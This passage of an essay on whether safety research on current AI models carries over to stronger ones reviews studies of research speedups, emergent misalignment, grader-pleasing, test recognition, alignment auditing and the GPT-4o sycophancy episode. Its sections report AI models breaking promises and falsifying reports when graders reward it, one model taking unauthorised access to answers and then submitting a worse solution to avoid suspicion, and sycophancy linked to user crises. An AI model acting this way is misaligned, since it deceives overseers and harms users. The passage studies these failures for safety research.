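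*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct measurement of research skill. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not count. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one specialised chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

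The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, improved more slowly and showed no such acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. By Shah's standard, the models look like very good tools. But the human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so these problems may not have required any.

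When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. TasteVal also gave every participant a problem to solve, so it does not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, which is the judgement ASAT thinks it may have got wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside a lab, which the independent evaluator studied for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on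 the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Google's October assessment of its own research was more cautious. AI systems that greatly speed up research under human direction may therefore be close, or already in use at one company, while systems that run the research alone are further off.

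This strengthens the case for present-system research. As today's models get closer to the ones ASAT worries about, Ord's nearsightedness counts less against working on them, and a team should assume a higher chance of transfer. A project that ASAT was right to reject in 2022 could be worth doing in 2026, so a team needs to revisit old rejections as well as judge new proposals. Delay also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace doubles, models advance as far during a one-year delay as they used to in two years.

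A team also has a reason to wait if AI is getting better at research, because later work will be cheaper. An attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. But before a lab hands safety research to an AI, it has to find out whether it can trust the AI to do it, and it can't leave that check to the AI itself.

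## Does work on current models carry over to stronger ones?

Whether work on current models transfers depends partly on what has to carry over. It might be a finding, such as the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples; a technique for changing a model, such as inoculation prompting; or a tool for measuring one, such as a honeypot test. It might also be a trait, which a model can pass on when a lab trains its successor on the older model's answers.

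Techniques, tests and findings from current models can each carry over to stronger ones without the others. If a technique stops working on a new model, the test that reveals the failure still works there. The usual reasons for doubting transfer are that people will be less able to judge stronger models and that weak models may behave well only because they aren't capable of behaving badly. Both reasons apply mostly to techniques and to findings that a model is safe, and much less to findings that models have some weakness.

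### A rehearsal with GPT-2 and GPT-4

In December 2023, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried to study the supervision of superhuman AI using models that already existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a weak model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure of success was

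(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also reinforced its own confident answers, even when they disagreed with the supervisor's. But the basic method did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how labs train assistants.

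Burns and colleagues acknowledged two important differences between their experiment and the future problem of supervising superhuman models. GPT-4 might have difficulty imitating a small model's mistakes, whereas a superhuman model trained on billions of pages of human writing might imitate human mistakes easily. GPT-4's pretraining data also included examples of people performing similar tasks, so its knowledge may have been easier to bring out than superhuman knowledge would be. Both differences could make the result look better than it should.

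OpenAI disbanded the team behind this work in May 2024, after its two leaders left. Other researchers continued to use weaker models as supervisors. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for example, the smaller Gemini model judged the larger one, and the larger model learned to fool it. The 2023 experiment could not have revealed that failure, because the supervisor finished labelling before the student began to learn.

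### Weaknesses that came back

Emergent misalignment has reappeared in several models since Betley and colleagues found it in GPT-4o. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on insecure code and had an AI judge rate the alignment of their answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's score fell from 93 to 68, and the newer GPT-4.1's fell from 93 to 42. The scores of two of Alibaba's large Qwen models fell from 93 to 61 and from 89 to 54. Training on secure code also lowered the Qwen models' scores by 5 to 11 points, so insecure code does not explain all of their decline.

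Models at more than one company have also reasoned about how to please their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects examples from system cards, the documents in which labs report their tests of a new model. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. According to another system card, Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

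These cases support Steinhardt's claim that findings can outlast the models they came from. A team that had studied grader-pleasing in 2025 would have learned something useful about the models of 2026. But all of this evidence concerns problems that persisted, and a finding that a model behaves well may not hold even until the end of that model's training.

### Early and late in one training run

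A model that tries to do what its developers want and a model that tries to do what its grader rewards behave identically as long as the two agree. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and used synthetic document fine-tuning on each. One copy's documents described a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If R is the rate at which a copy writes in the first style, the measure is

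logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm lets the measure register changes in behaviour that is already very rare or very common.

Documents that described only one party's preferences gave misleading results. In an early trial, a model that was supposed to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences removed this ambiguity. The documents also avoided describing how any AI behaved, so the models had no example to imitate.

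Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from early to late in an RL run meant to make it more capable. The snapshots had no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. For each snapshot, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering three coding styles and every conflict between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Preferences in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but on the other two it was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

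The researchers then created conflicts involving honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish the job only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing the task | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

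The late snapshot was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Anyone who tested only the early snapshot would have concluded that beliefs about the grader made little difference to o3's honesty, which would have been badly wrong for the same model later in the run. But the measuring tool worked at both stages, and the researchers found the problem without waiting for a superhuman system.

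The direction of a result may also carry over between models even when its size does not. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

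### Why RL might favour seeking reward

Developers can make a trait more common without ever rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In its simplest form, with w for fitness and z for the trait, the change in the trait's average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and for reasons unrelated to the flattery, these answers earn an average reward of 0.8 while the rest earn 0.5. The overall average is 0.56. If training made each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share with flattery would rise to 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.56, or about 29%. Real training is messier, but in a small simulation the equation closely matched the changes. Traits became more common when they were positively correlated with reward and less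 common when they were negatively correlated, and a trait that no answer displayed could not change.

Reward-seeking should benefit from this process because it helps on many kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from before the o3 measurements, illustrates this with a mathematical model in which an AI either reasons about its grader or relies on task-specific skills. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and it also improves with use. Practice at predicting what a grader will reward may help in hundreds of training environments, while a task-specific trick may help in only one. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore start out very rare and still become the dominant approach if the training is varied enough.

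This result depends on assumptions that nobody has yet confirmed for real training runs. The model assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. A reader of the post objected that arithmetic also generalises well but isn't a form of reward-seeking. Varied training might then strengthen honest general abilities just as much.

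In December 2026, Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied RL will favour strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

If the prediction is right, adding more varied training examples, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, could backfire. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker may score just as well on the new examples as a model with the intended goal, so training would not correct it. A small experiment with little variety could then make a safety method look better than it would in a full-sized run.

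### Will the persona account survive?

Character training assumes that the Assistant's character largely determines what the model does. Marks and colleagues ask whether a model could also have goals outside that character, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end is a popular image of the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Between the two is a router, a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play. If a company trained a model to keep people chatting, the router might learn to switch to whichever character held their attention, even if none of the characters aimed to keep them chatting.

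Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the character may explain nearly everything. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, and it is easier to adapt an existing character than to build a new source of goals. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But RL can create goal-directed behaviour from nothing, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues therefore expect the first reason to weaken if developers greatly expand post-training. They had not noticed the persona account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

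The direct evidence for a hidden agent with steady aims is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a base model might. That counts against such an agent. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would get a probability puzzle, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the base model usually split such choices about evenly. The Assistant's preferences had evidently affected text that was supposed to be the user's.

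Harmful training may also damage the mechanisms a model uses to produce characters. Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different people and answer each of 30 questions about morality ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes in 19% of its answers before it was trained on insecure code and in 73% afterward. Across the four models, answers from the same character also became much less consistent. In one of the Qwen models, the internal patterns for different characters varied in fewer ways than before.

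The persona account predicts that the Assistant will become a different character, but not that all the characters will become cruder. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably, so a broad loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-4o also gave extreme answers 48% of the time after training on secure code, and much of the inconsistency appeared in that model too. Costa and Vicente used no RL, so their results show that fine-tuning can degrade the model's ability to portray characters, but they don't show that longer RL will.

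The character that emerges may not be coherent either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained copies of one Qwen model on six kinds of bad advice or code. After bad medical, financial or sports advice, the copies identified with a description of a misaligned AI in at least 96% of trials. After insecure code or bad legal or security advice, they always chose the description of an aligned AI. Yet these three copies gave harmful answers to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively, when the researchers counted the worst of ten answers to each. A misaligned persona might lie about being misaligned, which would reconcile these results with the persona account but make that account even harder to refute. Weckauff and colleagues suggest instead that training changed the traits behind harmful behaviour without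 much affecting those behind the model's description of itself.

The o3 results fit more than one of these explanations. Reward-seeking might be a trait of the Assistant, like a student caring more about marks than the subject, or it might come from a router that selects whichever character scores best. Researchers could try to change the Assistant's character with better stories and examples, but a router might just learn to present the good character when grading seems likely. Until researchers can tell which explanation is right, a team should not assume that character training will keep working as RL expands.

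### Recipes that need adjusting

Some techniques have stayed in use through several generations of models. Anthropic has had models revise their own answers according to written principles since 2022, and has used its newer character training since Claude Opus 4.5. Synthetic document fine-tuning has worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

But these techniques seldom carry over unchanged. When Højmark and colleagues used the standard recipe for synthetic documents, their models could state the new beliefs when asked directly but often failed to use them in programming tasks. Even after the researchers removed a marker from the start of each document and stopped mixing in ordinary text, models rarely recalled the beliefs in some tests. Google DeepMind had similar trouble with Gemini.

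Such failures can be hard to interpret, because a technique can seem to have stopped working when the model has little left to fix. OpenAI had used RL on realistic situations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements in behaviour, but it did not release the details of its training data. In December 2026, *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) replicated the core results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B. The training improved behaviour in subjects it had not covered and made the model harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. The effects were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

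Two other cases are clearer evidence against transfer. Claude 4's chat-based safety training did not carry over to tool use. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that training against scheming generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of being evaluated. A lab can respond to the first problem by adding tool use to its training data. The second is more worrying because awareness of evaluation tends to grow with ability and is hard to prevent.

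Published work probably overstates how often methods carry over to stronger models. Labs have more reason to describe methods they still use than ones they dropped after trying them on the next model.

### Tests that models recognise

A measuring tool has to work even if the model notices it is being tested. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised that a conflict between a grader and a user was a test, then wrote the code the user wanted. A naive evaluator would have recorded good behaviour. The researchers planted beliefs through training rather than in the prompt partly for this reason.

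Automated auditors, in which an AI questions another model in many scenarios to look for hidden faults, face the same problem. Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that the auditing systems labs use in production largely failed on AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours, when those models had been trained to resist discovery. Rosu and Wang tried to build a better auditor by training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose instructions contained a secret behaviour.

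At first the auditor learned to cheat by producing alarming findings or announcing conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and made half of the practice targets harmless. The small model scored 72.7 for audit quality on their scale, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and false alarms stayed very rare. It also did well on AuditBench models that had acquired their behaviours through fine-tuning, though it had never seen such models in training.

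This is good evidence of transfer to a new kind of target, but it doesn't show that an auditor can investigate a model much more capable than itself. An auditor doesn't have to last for years, though, because a lab can retrain it on each new generation, and the method for building a tool may carry over even when the tool does not.

According to Marks and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder (a tool for reading a model's internal activity) trained on a base model usually also works on the finished assistant. This is encouraging because it suggests that post-training leaves many of the model's concepts in place. Heavier RL could change that, and researchers can check with little effort by testing the same autoencoder on snapshots from a long RL run.

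### Traits that a successor inherits

A lab may pass a trait to its next model without understanding or even noticing it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), the Google DeepMind study of Gemini's doubts about the date, calls these "hereditary traits". Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher's intentions even though the researchers had deleted every example of the teacher acting on them. Students also picked up their teacher's preferences, even when the AI that filtered the data knew what to look for.

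Later models can also learn from earlier ones through the web. People post conversations with chatbots and write about them, and developers include those pages in pretraining data. Marks and colleagues think this already influences the characters current assistants play.

Later models can inherit behaviour from current ones, which is a reason to work on current models even if every present technique will soon be obsolete. Engels and Nanda point out that if a lab can get a good behaviour into a teacher model, perhaps through RL, transferring it afterwards should be easier. Bad traits pass on in the same way, so mistakes in one generation may also last longer than the methods that caused them.

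Most of this evidence comes from students that were no stronger than their teachers. In the Gemini experiment, the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro and the student was the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. A stronger successor might inherit less, particularly if it then goes through RL. The shipping-office experiment showed that later training can reverse a model's behaviour while the model still endorses its old rule. However, in the simulation in *Physics of RL*, a habit that a model uses more often also improves faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes a similar "rich-get-richer" effect. If real runs work this way, a good habit that is already common when RL begins could have a lasting advantage.

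### Hubinger and the optimists

Evan Hubinger, who had doubted Cotra's emphasis on useful tasks in 2021 and later joined Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he considers current models fairly well aligned. He remains very worried because he thinks researchers have hardly begun to face the hard parts, which are overseeing systems smarter than the people in charge and ensuring that models behave well for reasons that still hold in new situations. He worries most that RL on very long tasks, such as running a business, might select for models that seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

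Others, including Shah and Farquhar, were more hopeful in 2026. Marks and colleagues expect that, if the persona account holds, dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could then look for those traits inside a model, using the many examples of them in human writing.

These views are closer than they sound. Shah and Farquhar discuss systems not far beyond today's, while the problems Hubinger considers hardest arise mostly in stronger ones. Marks and colleagues also accept that heavier post-training might undermine their account. The main disagreement is over how much training a good character can withstand, and present evidence better supports Hubinger's caution. The o3 snapshots became more sensitive to the grader as RL continued, and the effects of character documents have so far lasted well only through RL that pushed in the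 same direction.

### How to measure transfer

The best experiment would test the same safety techniques, unchanged, on several successive generations of models. A lab would draw perhaps twenty techniques at random from everything it had tried on one generation, including abandoned ones, to avoid survivorship bias. Before the trial, researchers who expect the techniques to transfer and researchers who doubt it would record their predictions for each one.

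The lab would then apply each technique, unchanged, to the next two generations and train matching copies without it. It would test both copies at several points during RL, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and vary the range of training environments to check van der Weij's prediction. People who had not worked on the techniques would write new tests after the freeze. For each technique, the result would be

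transfer = (improvement on the new model) / (improvement on the old model)

If a technique cut cheating from 40% to 10% on the old model and from 50% to 35% on the new one, its transfer would be the 15-point drop on the new model divided by the 30-point drop on the old one, or 0.5. The faults would have to be common in both untreated models, or the ratio wouldn't distinguish a failed technique from a problem that had gone away. Because techniques often need adjusting, a second group of copies should allow a week of retuning, to show whether the technique no longer works or only needs updating.

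Full training runs for twenty techniques would cost too much, but a large lab could afford shortened runs from the same base models. For a first version, the lab could apply techniques from 2024 to the models it has now and have an answer within months.

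## Would someone else have done the work?

A project that one team passes up is lost only if nobody else does it in time. Anthropic developed character training while ASAT was working on other things, so the method itself was not lost. Many people expect something similar of present-system research in general. They think companies will make current models safe because they sell them, whether or not researchers who worry about the future help.

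### Leaving it to the market

A company can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions or insults its users, so it has its own reasons to pay for evaluations, monitoring and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Labs already pay some independent evaluators for such work. Researchers who want to prevent catastrophes and the charitable money that supports them are both scarce, so on this view both should go to problems that no customer will pay to solve. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* estimates that only a few dozen people in the world are working on what it considers the main obstacles to aligning superintelligence.

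Some people also share Cotra's concern that work on current models could speed up AI development. They compare this work to charity-funded research on making today's self-driving cars safer. The cars would crash less, but people would also adopt them sooner.

The argument assumes that the qualities customers reward also make a model safe, which is sometimes true. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, so alignment has become a selling point. But in April 2025, OpenAI's efforts to please its users made one of its models less safe.

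### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which sometimes favours agreeable answers. Other changes involved ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which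 had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has weight w, the total rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher as long as w is below 1/3. Suppose w starts at 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.15. Either change alone raises w to 0.25, so testing it by itself would reveal no problem. Together they raise w to 0.4, and training then favours flattery.

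OpenAI's checks before launch missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy, even though the company's guidelines for its models explicitly discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares the results with the old model's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it.

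The New York Times later gave a harsher account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. As quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

After the launch, OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, hallucination (made-up facts) and bad personality traits, even if the A/B tests look good.

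### Faults that users like

Customer pressure did work in one respect. The model's flattery became obvious soon after its public release, and within days OpenAI withdrew an update it had considered a success.

But the wish to please users had also helped cause the fault. People who enjoy flattery may not complain about it, and a company that measures approval and return visits may mistake flattery for an improvement. Slower harm is even harder to notice. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, says that in March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the Times found nearly 50 cases of people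 who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

An update that lasted a few days can't explain all of these cases, and the figures do not show how many crises would have happened without ChatGPT. But the March emails suggest that the previous version already had a milder form of the problem, which reverting the update would not have fixed.

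One episode at one company is weak evidence of how often this happens. It also doesn't show that researchers funded by charities would have prevented it, since the missing test had to be part of OpenAI's own launch process. But it does count against the assumption that a company will deal with a fault just because the fault is in its product. Sycophancy is also a mild form of the oversight problem that worries Shah and his colleagues. Researchers who treated it as only a product fault and left it to the market would have missed a chance to study how such a failure gets past a lab's checks.

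Regulators can add pressure where customers don't, though they often act late. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy, child safety and user retention. That was in June 2026, more than a year after the update.

Customers also have little influence over models that only a lab's own staff use. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reported a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not deployed safeguards on these models. ASAT usually targets AI systems that greatly speed up AI research, and these systems will probably do much of that research inside labs before anyone can buy them.

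Companies in the same market differ widely, too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match published safety results to only 31. Just nine of those models had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but if customers insisted on evidence of safety, companies would probably publish more of it.

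Market pressure is therefore a good reason to leave companies to fix some faults, such as a chatbot insulting people, but a poor one when users like the fault or never see it. Character training falls in between, because customers may well pay for an honest, pleasant assistant but rarely see what it does when it has a chance to blackmail someone.

### What the labs publish

Publications are another way to find out what companies do without encouragement. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on making better use of human feedback, a category that includes debate, made up 39% of the papers, and research on the inner workings of models made up 24%. Only one paper was about model organisms, which are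 models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it. None was about controlling models that might be misaligned.

Companies don't publish everything they do, so Delaney and colleagues also asked how each kind of research might benefit a company's reputation, its compliance with regulation and the usefulness of its products. They rated research on model organisms poorly on all three. A model deliberately made deceptive might alarm the public, and if the research showed that a company had known of a danger, a court might be more likely to find it negligent. They therefore expected most companies to avoid this work. They thought companies would do more work on control if outsiders first showed that it was promising. This has happened at Google DeepMind, and Farquhar and Shah expect the safety of its models to depend on control measures in the near future.

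Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample to ask whether research extends from models in the lab to models in everyday use. They began with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies and six American universities. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort those into eight categories by title and abstract. If several institutions had worked on a paper, each got credit in proportion to its number of authors.

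The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of which takes place before a model's release. The researchers roughly estimated that only 15% to 35% of the testing papers dealt substantively with models in use. Separately, they searched all the generative AI papers for keywords related to areas where deployed models pose high risks.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
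|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 |
| Behaviour, such as sycophancy and persuasion | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

These areas account for about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. Both figures are shares of all generative AI research, so they are smaller than shares of safety research would be, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The difference between the two groups is more informative. The universities wrote a little over twice as many papers overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation.

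Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect partly to commercial incentives and partly to a preoccupation with existential risk, though they did not test either explanation. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* seems to make the opposite complaint, that labs focus too much on their products. They could both be right, because labs do a lot of research on getting models to follow instructions, which helps sell the models, but publish little about how those models affect users.

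A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers all 55,794 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with the last of that year's conferences still to come. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. A team that doesn't work on a popular subject can therefore be more confident than before that someone else will. Over the whole period, there were 657 papers on interpretability and 164 on scalable oversight, which includes debate, but only nine on control and five on model organisms.

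None of these counts can show how a lab divides its effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) classified the labs' publications by title, and Anthropic's share of safety research appeared to be falling. A reader pointed out that the count had left out Anthropic's separate alignment site, which carried many posts, including its one on inoculation prompting. Another commented that labs publish little of their work on making their best models more capable, so outsiders can't tell what fraction of all their research is about safety. A count of papers also couldn't have revealed that OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

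### Work that only a lab can do

In early 2025 Shah explained how ASAT decides which work to do itself and which to leave to others. He used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important, because it had hired very talented people. He had since come to favour projects whose results Google would eventually want to build into its own practice, or projects that needed something labs have and others lack, such as the weights of the best models, enormous computing power or confidential knowledge. He said that plenty of important work met at least one of these conditions, and that the rest did not look much more important.

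Team members who wanted to do other kinds of work could do it with outside researchers. Over the previous year, about ten team members had supervised some 50 external researchers, who had produced about 25 papers. According to one person quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, some researchers without access to models feel that their work is less relevant.

Character training met both of Shah's conditions. Tice and colleagues could train small models on stories about good AIs, but only Google could test such stories on Gemini and use the result in the product. Yet none of the goals Shah listed for 2025 concerned Gemini's character. That was reasonable when he wrote the list, because the first strong evidence was just appearing. By the spring, his rule would have been a reason to add character training. The rule identifies the work a lab is best placed to do, but the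 team still had to believe that this work would matter for later models.

The same reasoning helps test Farquhar and Shah's claim that much of ASAT's future-focused research might not exist without ASAT. The claim is only partly convincing for debate. Proofs about debate require no access to Gemini, and several other groups have run experiments, though using debate to train a large model is harder outside a lab. The claim is more plausible for MONA, which gives up some reward to prevent a failure that labs can still mostly catch by other means, so a product team had little reason to invent it. Farquhar and Shah acknowledge that many of their ideas gain nothing from being inside a lab, and that it can be better to pursue those elsewhere.

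Perhaps safety research on current systems and on future ones don't compete much. The safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, compared their funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". Donors who cared about advanced AI would probably not have paid for safety work that applied only to current systems. People concerned with social justice were also more likely to study biased algorithms, while those concerned with the distant future were more likely to study superintelligence. She thought the two fields competed mainly for media attention, and she would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence.

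Later evidence supports her point about talent. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) searched 6,442 papers for terms typical of AI safety and of AI ethics, and only 9.5% contained both kinds. This difference in vocabulary suggests two fairly separate communities, though the fields may still recruit some of the same people.

Krakovna was describing the whole field, but a single team does face this trade-off. In early 2025 Shah said that ASAT was much shorter of people than of computing power. He guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing. A researcher who spends a year on debate cannot spend it on Gemini's character. The money may also come from fewer sources than Krakovna's comparison suggests. In the count of conference papers, researchers credited Open Philanthropy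 in 120 safety papers and the next largest philanthropic funder in only ten. If one funder supports that much research, its opinion about which work will transfer can affect many projects.

### Borrowing another lab's method

If labs could easily use each other's results, each could specialise. Google DeepMind could study future systems, Anthropic could study character, and each could read the other's papers.

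The sycophancy episode suggests that knowing the research on a risk is not enough to prevent it. Strauss and colleagues list several papers on sycophancy from before the GPT-4o update, including work by Anthropic. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes prefer a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on thumbs-up data carries a very similar risk. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company had its own research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But nobody had turned this knowledge into a test that could stop a launch.

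So a lab can have the published findings and its own researchers and still release the faulty model. The findings help when the people who know about them can change the training data, the reward or the launch tests.

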